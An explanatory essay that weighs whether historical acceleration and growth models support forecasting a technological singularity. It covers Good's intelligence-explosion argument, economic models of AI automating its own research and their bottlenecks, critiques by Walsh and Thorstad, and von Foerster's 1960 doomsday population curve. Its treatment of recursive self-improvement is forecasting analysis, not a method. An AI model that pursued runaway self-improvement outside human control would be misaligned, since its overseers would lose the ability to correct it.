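# Can past one-off boosts to technological progress support extrapolating to a singularity?

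## What is being extrapolated, and what a one-off boost does to a trend

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. Writers have argued for it in two ways. One is to extend a historical trend, arguing that because tools, machines and computers have improved at a rising pace, the pace will keep rising until people can no longer understand the changes. The other is to propose a mechanism, usually artificial intelligence (AI) that designs better AI. This second argument needs no long historical trend. The same author often uses both, but they rest on different evidence and can fail for different reasons.

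Extending the trend is the older habit. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the doubling rate of coal extraction, derived from it a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, and eventually applied the law to thought itself. Later writers mostly started from computer chips instead of coal. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, summed up their core claim: technological change feeds on itself, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. In its strong form the claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, which a forecaster can extend. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

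1. Technological progress has accelerated.
2. The acceleration will continue.
3. Progress that keeps accelerating soon reaches a singularity.
4. So a singularity is near.

Historical data can directly support only the claim that progress has accelerated. That the acceleration will continue needs some further reason, and here the main objection comes in:

1. Much of the past acceleration came from changes that a society can make only once, or from taking the easiest discoveries first.
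2. A change of that sort adds to growth only while it is under way, and easy discoveries run out.
3. So a trend recorded during those years is no guide to growth after them.

A country can raise the share of children who finish secondary school from one in ten to nine in ten only once. The share of workers who do research also has a ceiling, even if it is distant. Low-hanging fruit is a slightly different problem, because research effort can keep growing, but researchers make the easy discoveries first and the same effort later yields less. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees this pattern in AI, where many systems progressed quickly at first and then became hard to improve. He thinks this helps explain why early AI researchers promised so much.

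The objection removes a reason for expecting a singularity, but it isn't a reason to rule one out. Its strength depends on how much of the past acceleration came from changes that nobody can repeat.

### Three senses of "singularity"

A singularity, in the mathematical sense relevant here, is a finite date at which a growth formula goes to infinity. The philosopher David Chalmers gives an example in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose that machines as capable as people need two years to design successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Those successors do the same amount of work in one year, the next generation in six months, and the next in three. The intervals add up to four years, so the formula gives infinitely many generations within that time. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this. The formula must therefore stop applying some time before that date, though the changes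 by then may still be enormous.

He uses "singularity" only for something less extreme, an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Intelligence wouldn't have to become infinite for this to count as a singularity, and its growth could stop at some physical limit far above human ability.

In a third sense, a singularity is a limit on prediction. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the term, compared the arrival of minds greater than ours to a horizon past which people cannot see. A single large jump in machine intelligence could create that limit even if progress then stopped, so a singularity in this sense does not require progress to follow any particular curve.

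These senses require different evidence. A rising curve of world output might suggest a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date, but it cannot show that machines can design better machines. Walsh points out that many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. An exponential curve has no special point, so to get a date from one, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and much of the argument then depends on that choice.

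The best-known early use of the word fits none of the senses neatly. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, though people often repeat them as von Neumann's own. They include no growth rate, mechanism or date. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If Ulam meant it technically, which is unclear, the image is closer to a breakdown of prediction than to a curve shooting upward.

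In the same obituary, Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of future events through "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events that led to it were right, but his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards proved wrong. Analytic continuation works because the functions it applies to have values on a small stretch that determine their values elsewhere, which isn't true of history or economic time series.

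### Good's argument from machine design

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued from a definition where others had argued from a trend. His reasoning has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
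3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not show that anyone can build one. In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build a human-level machine at all, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He did not explain how he arrived at double, and his guess in effect assumes that difficulty does not rise steeply just above the human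 level.

The step from one better machine to an explosion also needs an argument, and Chalmers offers one. If people build a machine that is better at design than they are, it can design a better machine than any they can design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. That reasoning holds, but the process continues at full strength only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis.

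Even if machines keep designing better machines, as Good said they would, how intelligent they become depends on the size of each improvement. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, running 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, they compound to about 21% in total, however many generations follow. Walsh makes the same point with a larger first step: a system whose every improvement is half the size of the one before can improve itself forever without exceeding double its original intelligence.

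Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubts that they set in early. He argues that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce very large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. The example is weaker than it looks because it compares designers who face the same problem at the same time, whereas diminishing returns concern whether the next problem is harder than the last.

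Good's argument does not rely on a historical trend, so finding that past surges came from one-off boosts would not weaken it, and past acceleration does little to strengthen it. Whether the argument holds depends on the returns to machine design.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, so the doubling time stays constant, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level, so doubling times shrink and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, as Walsh's example, 1/(1 − t), does at t = 1. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a limit.

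The four series below all start at 10 and reach 12 after one step. The linear series adds 2 each time, the exponential series adds 20%, the S-curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic series is 60 divided by (6 minus the step number).

| Step | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 15 |
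| 3 | 16 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 23.6 | 24.9 | 60 |
| 6 | 22 | 27.5 | 29.9 | infinite |
| 20 | 50 | 87 | 383 | none |

At step 2 the values all lie between 14 and 15, too close to tell apart if measurements may be off by 5% in either direction. The hyperbolic series soon becomes easy to distinguish from the other two. The S-curve and the exponential are still only about 5% apart at step 5, but by step 20 the exponential is more than four times the S-curve. An S-curve far below its ceiling grows by nearly the same percentage at each step, as an exponential does, so early data reveal very little about where the ceiling is.

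Sceptics who fit S-curves have this problem too. Fisher and Severini describe a 2005 forecast by Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of singularity predictions, who fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had offered his figure as notional. Internet adoption at least has a known maximum of 100% of the population, while technology as a whole has no obvious maximum.

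The shape of a trend can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If a measure of intelligence doubles every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Chalmers and Walsh both accept that claims of explosive growth in intelligence depend on the scale chosen. Intelligence has no natural unit, as coal has the tonne, so a trend that curves upward on one test may be straight on another.

### A ten-year boost, worked through

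Suppose an index of technology stands at 100 and grows 2% a year. Something then raises its growth to 5% for ten years, after which growth returns to 2%. At the end of the fast decade the index is at about 163, which is 34% higher than the 122 it would have reached on the old path. Both paths grow at 2% from then on, so the gap stays at 34%, and the index reaches every later level about 15 years sooner than it would have without the boost.

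Economists call this a level effect, meaning a lasting rise in how much a society has achieved, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. If growth had stayed at 5%, the index would have risen further above its old path every year, reaching about 2.8 times that path after 35 years.

At the end of the fifth fast year, the index stands at 128 and an observer has five noiseless readings of exactly 5% growth. Projecting 5% for another 30 years gives 552, but the index actually reaches 267. More careful statistics would not have helped, because a level effect and a growth effect produce identical numbers throughout the first ten years. Knowing the cause of the boost would have helped. If it came from a share of school-leavers that started at 40% and rose by five percentage points a year, the share is 65% in the fifth year, and the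 observer can work out that it can keep rising at that rate for at most seven more years.

Even this mistaken projection yields only exponential growth. An observer who saw growth rise from 2% to 5% and expected the rate to keep climbing in the same way would be projecting growth that heads toward a singularity, and a single boost is enough to cause either mistake.

But if a new boost began whenever the last ran out, the index would grow at 5% indefinitely, even though no single boost lasted more than ten years. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes essentially this argument. According to Fisher and Severini, he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but holds that successive technologies form a cascade, each curve steeper than the one before, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Modis answers that the total may itself be in the middle of one large S-curve. For the pace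 to keep rising, new boosts would have to grow larger or arrive closer together. They have sometimes done so in the past, but they may not do so again.

For any record of faster progress, we therefore need to ask what caused the speed-up and whether that cause can recur or feed itself. A cause can recur if another change of similar size can take its place, and it feeds itself if the progress it brings makes it stronger. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three possible self-feeding loops in AI development, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only the training of new models, while the chip-production loop requires building new factories.

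A feedback loop can still fade, as the halving series does. How strong it must be to keep accelerating is a question for growth theory. Handing research over to machines might itself be another one-off boost, because their share of the work can rise from zero to 100% only once.

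## Growth theory: when gains compound and when they run out

Economists often describe the link between research and technology with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With it we can work out when a boost to research has only a level effect, and with one change it also covers research done by AI:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much researchers add to it per year.
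- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to extra researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) is how existing technology affects further discovery. If φ is positive, earlier ideas make later ones easier to find. If it is negative, researchers have taken the easy ideas and the rest cost more.

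### Why a larger share of researchers has only a level effect

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produce slower and slower percentage growth. Growth stays constant only if the top rises as fast as the bottom. If the research workforce grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

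g = λn / (1−φ)

This formula includes the growth rate of the research workforce but not the share of people who do research. Because that share cannot rise forever, the workforce eventually grows only as fast as the population.

With λ = 1, φ = 0 and a research workforce that grows 2% a year, technology also grows 2% a year. If a country doubles the share of its people in research overnight, growth jumps to 4%, then falls to 3% after 20 years, 2.5% after 50 and 2.1% after a century. Growth eventually returns to 2%, with technology at twice the level it would otherwise have reached.

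In practice, the share rises gradually, which makes the boost harder to recognise. If the share rises by 3% of itself each year while the population grows 2%, technology growth climbs from 2% to about 3.2% after 20 years and 4.2% after 40, on its way to 5%. After four decades of rising growth, an observer might think a singularity was starting. A share that began at 1% would still be under 5% after 50 years, so it wouldn't seem close to its ceiling.

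This holds only if φ is below 1. At φ = 1, A drops out of the fraction, and doubling the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Above 1, growth accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that estimate φ to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. So for research done by people, growth theory supports the objection to extending the trend.

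### When technology supplies the researchers

So far the number of researchers has come from outside the equation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists bring it inside. Let AI do all the research, let C be the computing power devoted to it, and let A be the efficiency with which AI software uses that power. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives:

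dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ)

Each doubling of A now has two effects. It doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, and it multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by 2^(1−φ). With computing power fixed, progress accelerates if the first effect is larger, which means that λ must exceed 1−φ. For φ below 1, that is the same as:

r = λ / (1−φ) > 1

This r is the returns parameter, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for λ+φ instead, but the threshold is still 1.)

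The length of later doublings depends on r. If 1−φ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before it when λ = 1.3, and 1.23 times as long when λ = 0.7.

| Months needed | λ = 1.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd doubling | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 10th doubling | 1.8 | 12 | 78 |
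| First ten together | 56 | 120 | 363 |
| Infinitely many | 64 | never | never |

Ten doublings make technology about a thousand times better. They take under five years in the first case and 30 years in the last, although the length of the second doubling differs by only five months between the two cases.

If duplication keeps λ at or below 1, an r of 1.3 requires a positive φ. For instance, with λ = 0.65 and 1−φ = 0.5, r is still 1.3, but each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about ten years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but we need to know λ and φ separately to tell how quickly.

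If r is below 1 and computing power stays fixed, automated research is another boost that fades. But if computing power grows at a steady rate c, the same equation gives long-run growth of r·c/(1−r). At r = 0.7 that is 2.3 times c, whereas a human workforce growing at the same rate would give 0.7 times c. Automation would therefore raise growth without causing a singularity, for as long as companies could keep adding chips.

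The infinite series in the table comes from treating improvement as continuous. Ord objects that AI improves in cycles, because one system has to exist before it can help build the next. He calls the length of a cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least a month, at most 64 cycles fit into 64 months. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, though it could be enormous and grow faster than any exponential. Growth could reach infinity by a fixed date only if the cycles shortened towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would shorten fast enough, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero, so he treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the default result of a strong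 feedback loop.

Another difficulty is that A here measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord says that the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers explodes while their ability stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sharpens this objection by noting that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, which is implausible. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

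### Tasks that resist automation

The bottleneck argument in this debate comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who used a model of tasks to study AI and growth. When tasks depend on one another, the ones that machines cannot speed up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does that part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and if AI does it a hundred times faster, about 11. Even if AI did it instantly, the other ten days of work would remain, so the project can never go more than ten times faster.

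Automating a task is thus a one-off boost, and further acceleration depends on what happens to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over half of the last ten days of work, the limit on the speedup rises from ten times to twenty. If the remaining work shrinks by a tenth every year, the limit grows exponentially, at about 11% a year, and if AI takes over the last task, the limit disappears.

The example also assumes that people can't work around the slow tasks. Real research teams may be able to do so to some extent, such as by thinking harder about which experiments to run when computing power is scarce, but how much this helps is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues describe one inconclusive attempt to estimate how far labour can replace experimental computing in AI research. They list human judgement, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an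 intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists computing power and data as constraints that could slow software progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI could cause a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that then stops. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress is rapid at first, but as that process comes to need little compute, the other uses nearly all of the total, and improving the first any further makes little difference. A spurt can also end because a process is near its limit. Their example is the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. During either spurt, the feedback loop would pass the test for acceleration, so passing at one time does not show that the loop will keep passing.

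### Feedback across hardware, software and the wider economy

Software improvements are only one way for AI to speed up its own development. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

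Growth in two fields can accelerate when they improve together, even if it would slow down in either field alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and hardware research by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Growth in either field alone would slow down, because 0.8 is below 1. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates. Each field has to speed up the other. If better software did nothing for hardware research, hardware growth would slow down, and software growth would then slow down too. In larger networks of fields, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects, a single number for the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1.

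The economic loop works the same way. More capable AI raises output or a company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could accelerate progress even if AI software stopped improving.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and adding 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. The six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, so it is not a forecast of how soon a singularity might arrive from today. If some of the AI progress used for calibration came from easy discoveries, the real feedback loops may be weaker than the simulated ones.

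Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for the loop through chip technology and 80% for the loop through chip production. These are judgements backed only by qualitative reasons. The order is plausible, since building another factory to a known design needs no new discovery. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe fully automated production as a case in which machines can self-replicate. If each machine builds copies at a constant rate, the number of machines grows exponentially without any new ideas. For the growth rate to rise, the machines would also have to improve or become faster to build.

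The existence of a feedback loop proves little by itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design chips. Whether AI's loop is different depends on its strength, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Taking r to be about 1, they find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips. From reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, they estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think the figure has been rising.

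Even a loop above the threshold might not raise output in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter for most work. Progress on algorithms could accelerate while other abilities lag, for example because there is too little data to train them. AI research would then speed up without the higher output that the economic loop requires.

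### Can shrinking gains add up to an explosion?

In Walsh's example, each gain is half the previous one, so the total is finite. Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that some diminishing gains have no finite total. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit.

His mathematics is correct and refutes the claim that diminishing returns always put a ceiling on intelligence. But the series grows extremely slowly. A system that starts at an intelligence of 1 and gains 1/n in its nth generation needs 4,550 generations to become ten times as intelligent. At one generation a year, that would take 4,550 years, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

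The result changes if the generations also get shorter. Ord proves that gains of 1/n are enough for a singularity if the length of the nth generation falls slightly faster than 1/n, say as 1/n^1.01. At that rate, if the first generation takes a year, the singularity takes about a century to arrive. Walsh and Yampolskiy argue about the size of the gains, but any prediction also depends on the time between them.

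Yampolskiy also suggests that a system's discoveries might grow in impact as it improves, and concludes that undiminished returns are "just as possible" as diminished ones. He offers no evidence for giving the two equal weight, and in earlier work he wrote that diminishing returns set in quickly after a first phase of easy gains.

Ord gives more credit to another of Walsh's arguments, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability to do it. Walsh's evidence in 2016 was that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had become much better at recognising speech and images without improving deep learning itself. That evidence is now out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI, and helped write the code for new AI systems. But those cases don't show how much of the work of improving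 AI a system can take over, so the distinction still matters.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect their intelligence to then keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. He argues that research gets harder because good ideas run out, and that this would still happen if AI replaced human researchers. Measured research productivity has fallen in fields from drug discovery to computer chips, and Thorstad adds that even a slow decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

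The decline does compound, but so does the number of AI researchers. If AI software becomes a thousand times more efficient, the same chips can run a thousand times as many researchers. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, each researcher then contributes about 32 times less to the growth rate, so overall growth is about 32 times faster. If φ is −0.5 instead, each researcher contributes about 32,000 times less, and growth is about 32 times slower. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Thorstad acknowledges that many models used to argue for a singularity already include diminishing research productivity, so to defeat those arguments he would have to show that the decline is steep enough to keep r below 1.

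Thorstad next questions whether hardware growth is a good measure of growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because performance in both games is measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. The labour version of the feedback loop doesn't need a unit of intelligence, since it only counts how many AI researchers a chip can run, but it relies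 on the assumption that enough copies can make up for limited ability.

Thorstad is most convincing when he argues that the philosopher Nick Bostrom misused Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a model in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. The model requires improvement to get easier as intelligence rises. Bostrom supported this by supposing that roughly constant effort had produced the doublings in Moore's law. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, since by one estimate, keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Once we count that increase, the same record suggests that improvement was getting harder.

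Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on those who predict a singularity, because accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim. This is fair to someone who merely extends a curve, but less fair to the feedback models, in which temporary acceleration is not a special case. With computing power fixed, growth is steadily exponential only if r is exactly 1. Otherwise it accelerates or fades. Ord points out that the model could still be accurate across a very large range of capabilities before any physical limit ended the process.

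But those models usually keep λ and φ constant, and Thorstad's reply to Chalmers shows why that is a large assumption. Thorstad calls the example of Turing a local observation. It samples growth at a single point and, worse, that point is the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. An estimate of r from the first years of automated research would have the same weakness. We could use it to show that progress was accelerating at the time, but to predict a thousandfold improvement we would also need a reason to think that r will stay above 1 as the easier ideas run out.

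## Population and world output over thousands of years

A feedback loop like the ones economists propose for AI may already have run for most of human history, with people doing the research. Larger populations had more ideas, some of those ideas produced more food, and more food supported still larger populations. Estimates of population and output over thousands of years are our only record of how such a loop behaves across many doublings. Several authors have extrapolated from that record to a singularity, which three of them, writing in 1960, dated to Friday 13 November 2026.

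### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve went to infinity late in 2026. They argued that because people can communicate, a larger group can cooperate better against hunger and other dangers, so its growth rate might rise with its size. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, and the population follows an S-curve.

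They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and used least squares to find the best-fitting curve:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year, so the bracket is the time left until the singularity. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, and the fitted date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

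| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| mid-2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% |

The last row's populations match those in NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026). Until the 1990s the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the actual population began to fall behind its predictions in about 1993.

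But the acceleration had ended 30 years earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak growth rate to the early 1960s. It was then a little over 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%, whereas under the formula it keeps rising. The actual and predicted totals stayed close because in the 1960s the population was growing faster than the formula predicted, and the predicted total took decades to catch up. In 1990 the formula's total was still off by only about 6%.

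Part of the final surge was a one-off boost. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that medicine, sanitation and better food production had cut death rates in many parts of the world while birth rates stayed high. A country can reduce child deaths from one in four to almost none only once, and its population grows unusually fast until births fall too.

On this kind of curve, the number of years left is roughly 1 divided by the growth rate. At 2% growth that is 50 years, and at today's rate more than a century. Repeating the calculation now would give a date about a hundred years later than von Foerster's.

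### How serious the authors were

The fitted value of 2026.87 is rounded to two decimal places, so it covers about four days in mid-November. Von Foerster was born on 13 November, and Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of day was a joke. Most demographers seem to have thought the whole paper was a joke. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* recounts that Ansley Coale called it one in a letter to Science in 1961, and that the authors replied by suggesting he ask a physicist for help with the equations. Harold Dorn was harsher, writing in a passage that appears in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable. Judged by total population, the forecast took about 30 years to prove unreliable.

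MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes a paper by von Foerster and his co-authors that caused a sensation in newspapers and magazines worldwide. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted to joking. His archive shows that an early plan had humanity choking to death on the predicted day, before he and his co-authors settled on the funnier "squeezed to death". MacEachern also found that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to a letter in Science, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was itself a joke.

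Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster also wanted to show that a fixed formula is hopeless for predicting a system that adapts, and to press people to limit population growth before shortages limited it. Rocha wrote this autumn in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), responding to Javier Birchenall's comment in Science, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). He credits Birchenall with recovering the innovation in modelling in von Foerster's paper but thinks he missed its humour.

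The ending of the 1960 paper supports this reading, so the best-known extrapolation to a singularity may have been meant partly as a warning against extrapolation. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or just above two children per family. The world has never had one, but according to The Week the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

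### More people, more ideas, more people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for why population growth might accelerate. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Anyone may have a useful idea, and everyone can use it without using it up, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people.
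3. Before modern times, families with more food raised more surviving children, until income per person fell back to about where it had been.
4. So better technology led to a larger population, which improved technology faster.

Together these make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is almost exactly the relationship von Foerster and colleagues had fitted. This is also the ideas equation from growth theory, with population tied to technology as the number of AI researchers is tied to software efficiency.

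Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, illustrated the loop in a 2021 summary of research by Tom Davidson. Suppose every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small population might take 3,000 years to produce the first 100 ideas, a larger one 1,000 years to produce the next 100, and a still larger one 300 years to produce the 100 after that.

Kremer also looked for evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the populations of the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. He ranked these five populations by size in 10,000 BC and by level of technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched. If every order were equally likely, the chance of a match would be 1 in 120.

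However, the comparison covers only five regions, and the larger ones also had more land and more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Those advantages might have raised both population and technology even if the number of inventors had no effect. The comparison also shows only that larger populations developed more advanced technology over 11,500 years. That is a reason to believe in the loop, but we cannot use it to tell whether the loop was strong enough to make growth hyperbolic.

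### How the loop broke

The loop requires people to have more surviving children as they get richer, but eventually they began having fewer. Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. Open Philanthropy dates the break in the loop to around 1880 in the richer countries, where new ideas have since made people wealthier instead of more numerous. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly constant rate since 1900, roughly as the ideas equation implies for a steadily growing population without the loop.

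The essayist Scott Alexander made a similar argument about the whole world in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He plotted how long world output took to double over history. The doubling time fell for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but it stopped falling around 1960.

According to Alexander, people can have only so many children, so once technology improved faster than families could grow, income per person had to rise. Later, he says, parents who could have afforded large families chose small ones. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but as he points out, a tractor that does farm work cannot invent anything. Societies could still turn wealth into researchers by sending more people to college, but that is a one-off boost, whereas population growth had seemed able to continue indefinitely.

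His graph exaggerates how neat the old trend was. It plots years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so the 50 years from 1960 to 2010 take up as much of the axis as the 300 years from 1660 to 1960. If the scale counted back from 2100 instead, the recent period would be about 40% as wide as the earlier one, and the latest points would fall much closer to a straight line. But the slowdown doesn't depend on this choice, because doubling time also stops falling when it is plotted against the size of the economy, which needs no end date.

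The gap between 1880 and 1960 is easier to explain. Open Philanthropy notes that growth in world output kept rising until 1960 because poorer countries were catching up, even though growth at the frontier had levelled off. Catching up is a one-off boost because a country can adopt the leaders' existing technology only once.

If Kremer and Alexander are right, a feedback loop drove the long acceleration for thousands of years, until extra wealth no longer led to extra people. The usual objection to extrapolation, that the acceleration was just a series of one-off boosts, would then be wrong. But a forecaster in 1900 who had correctly identified the loop would still have been wrong to extrapolate from it.

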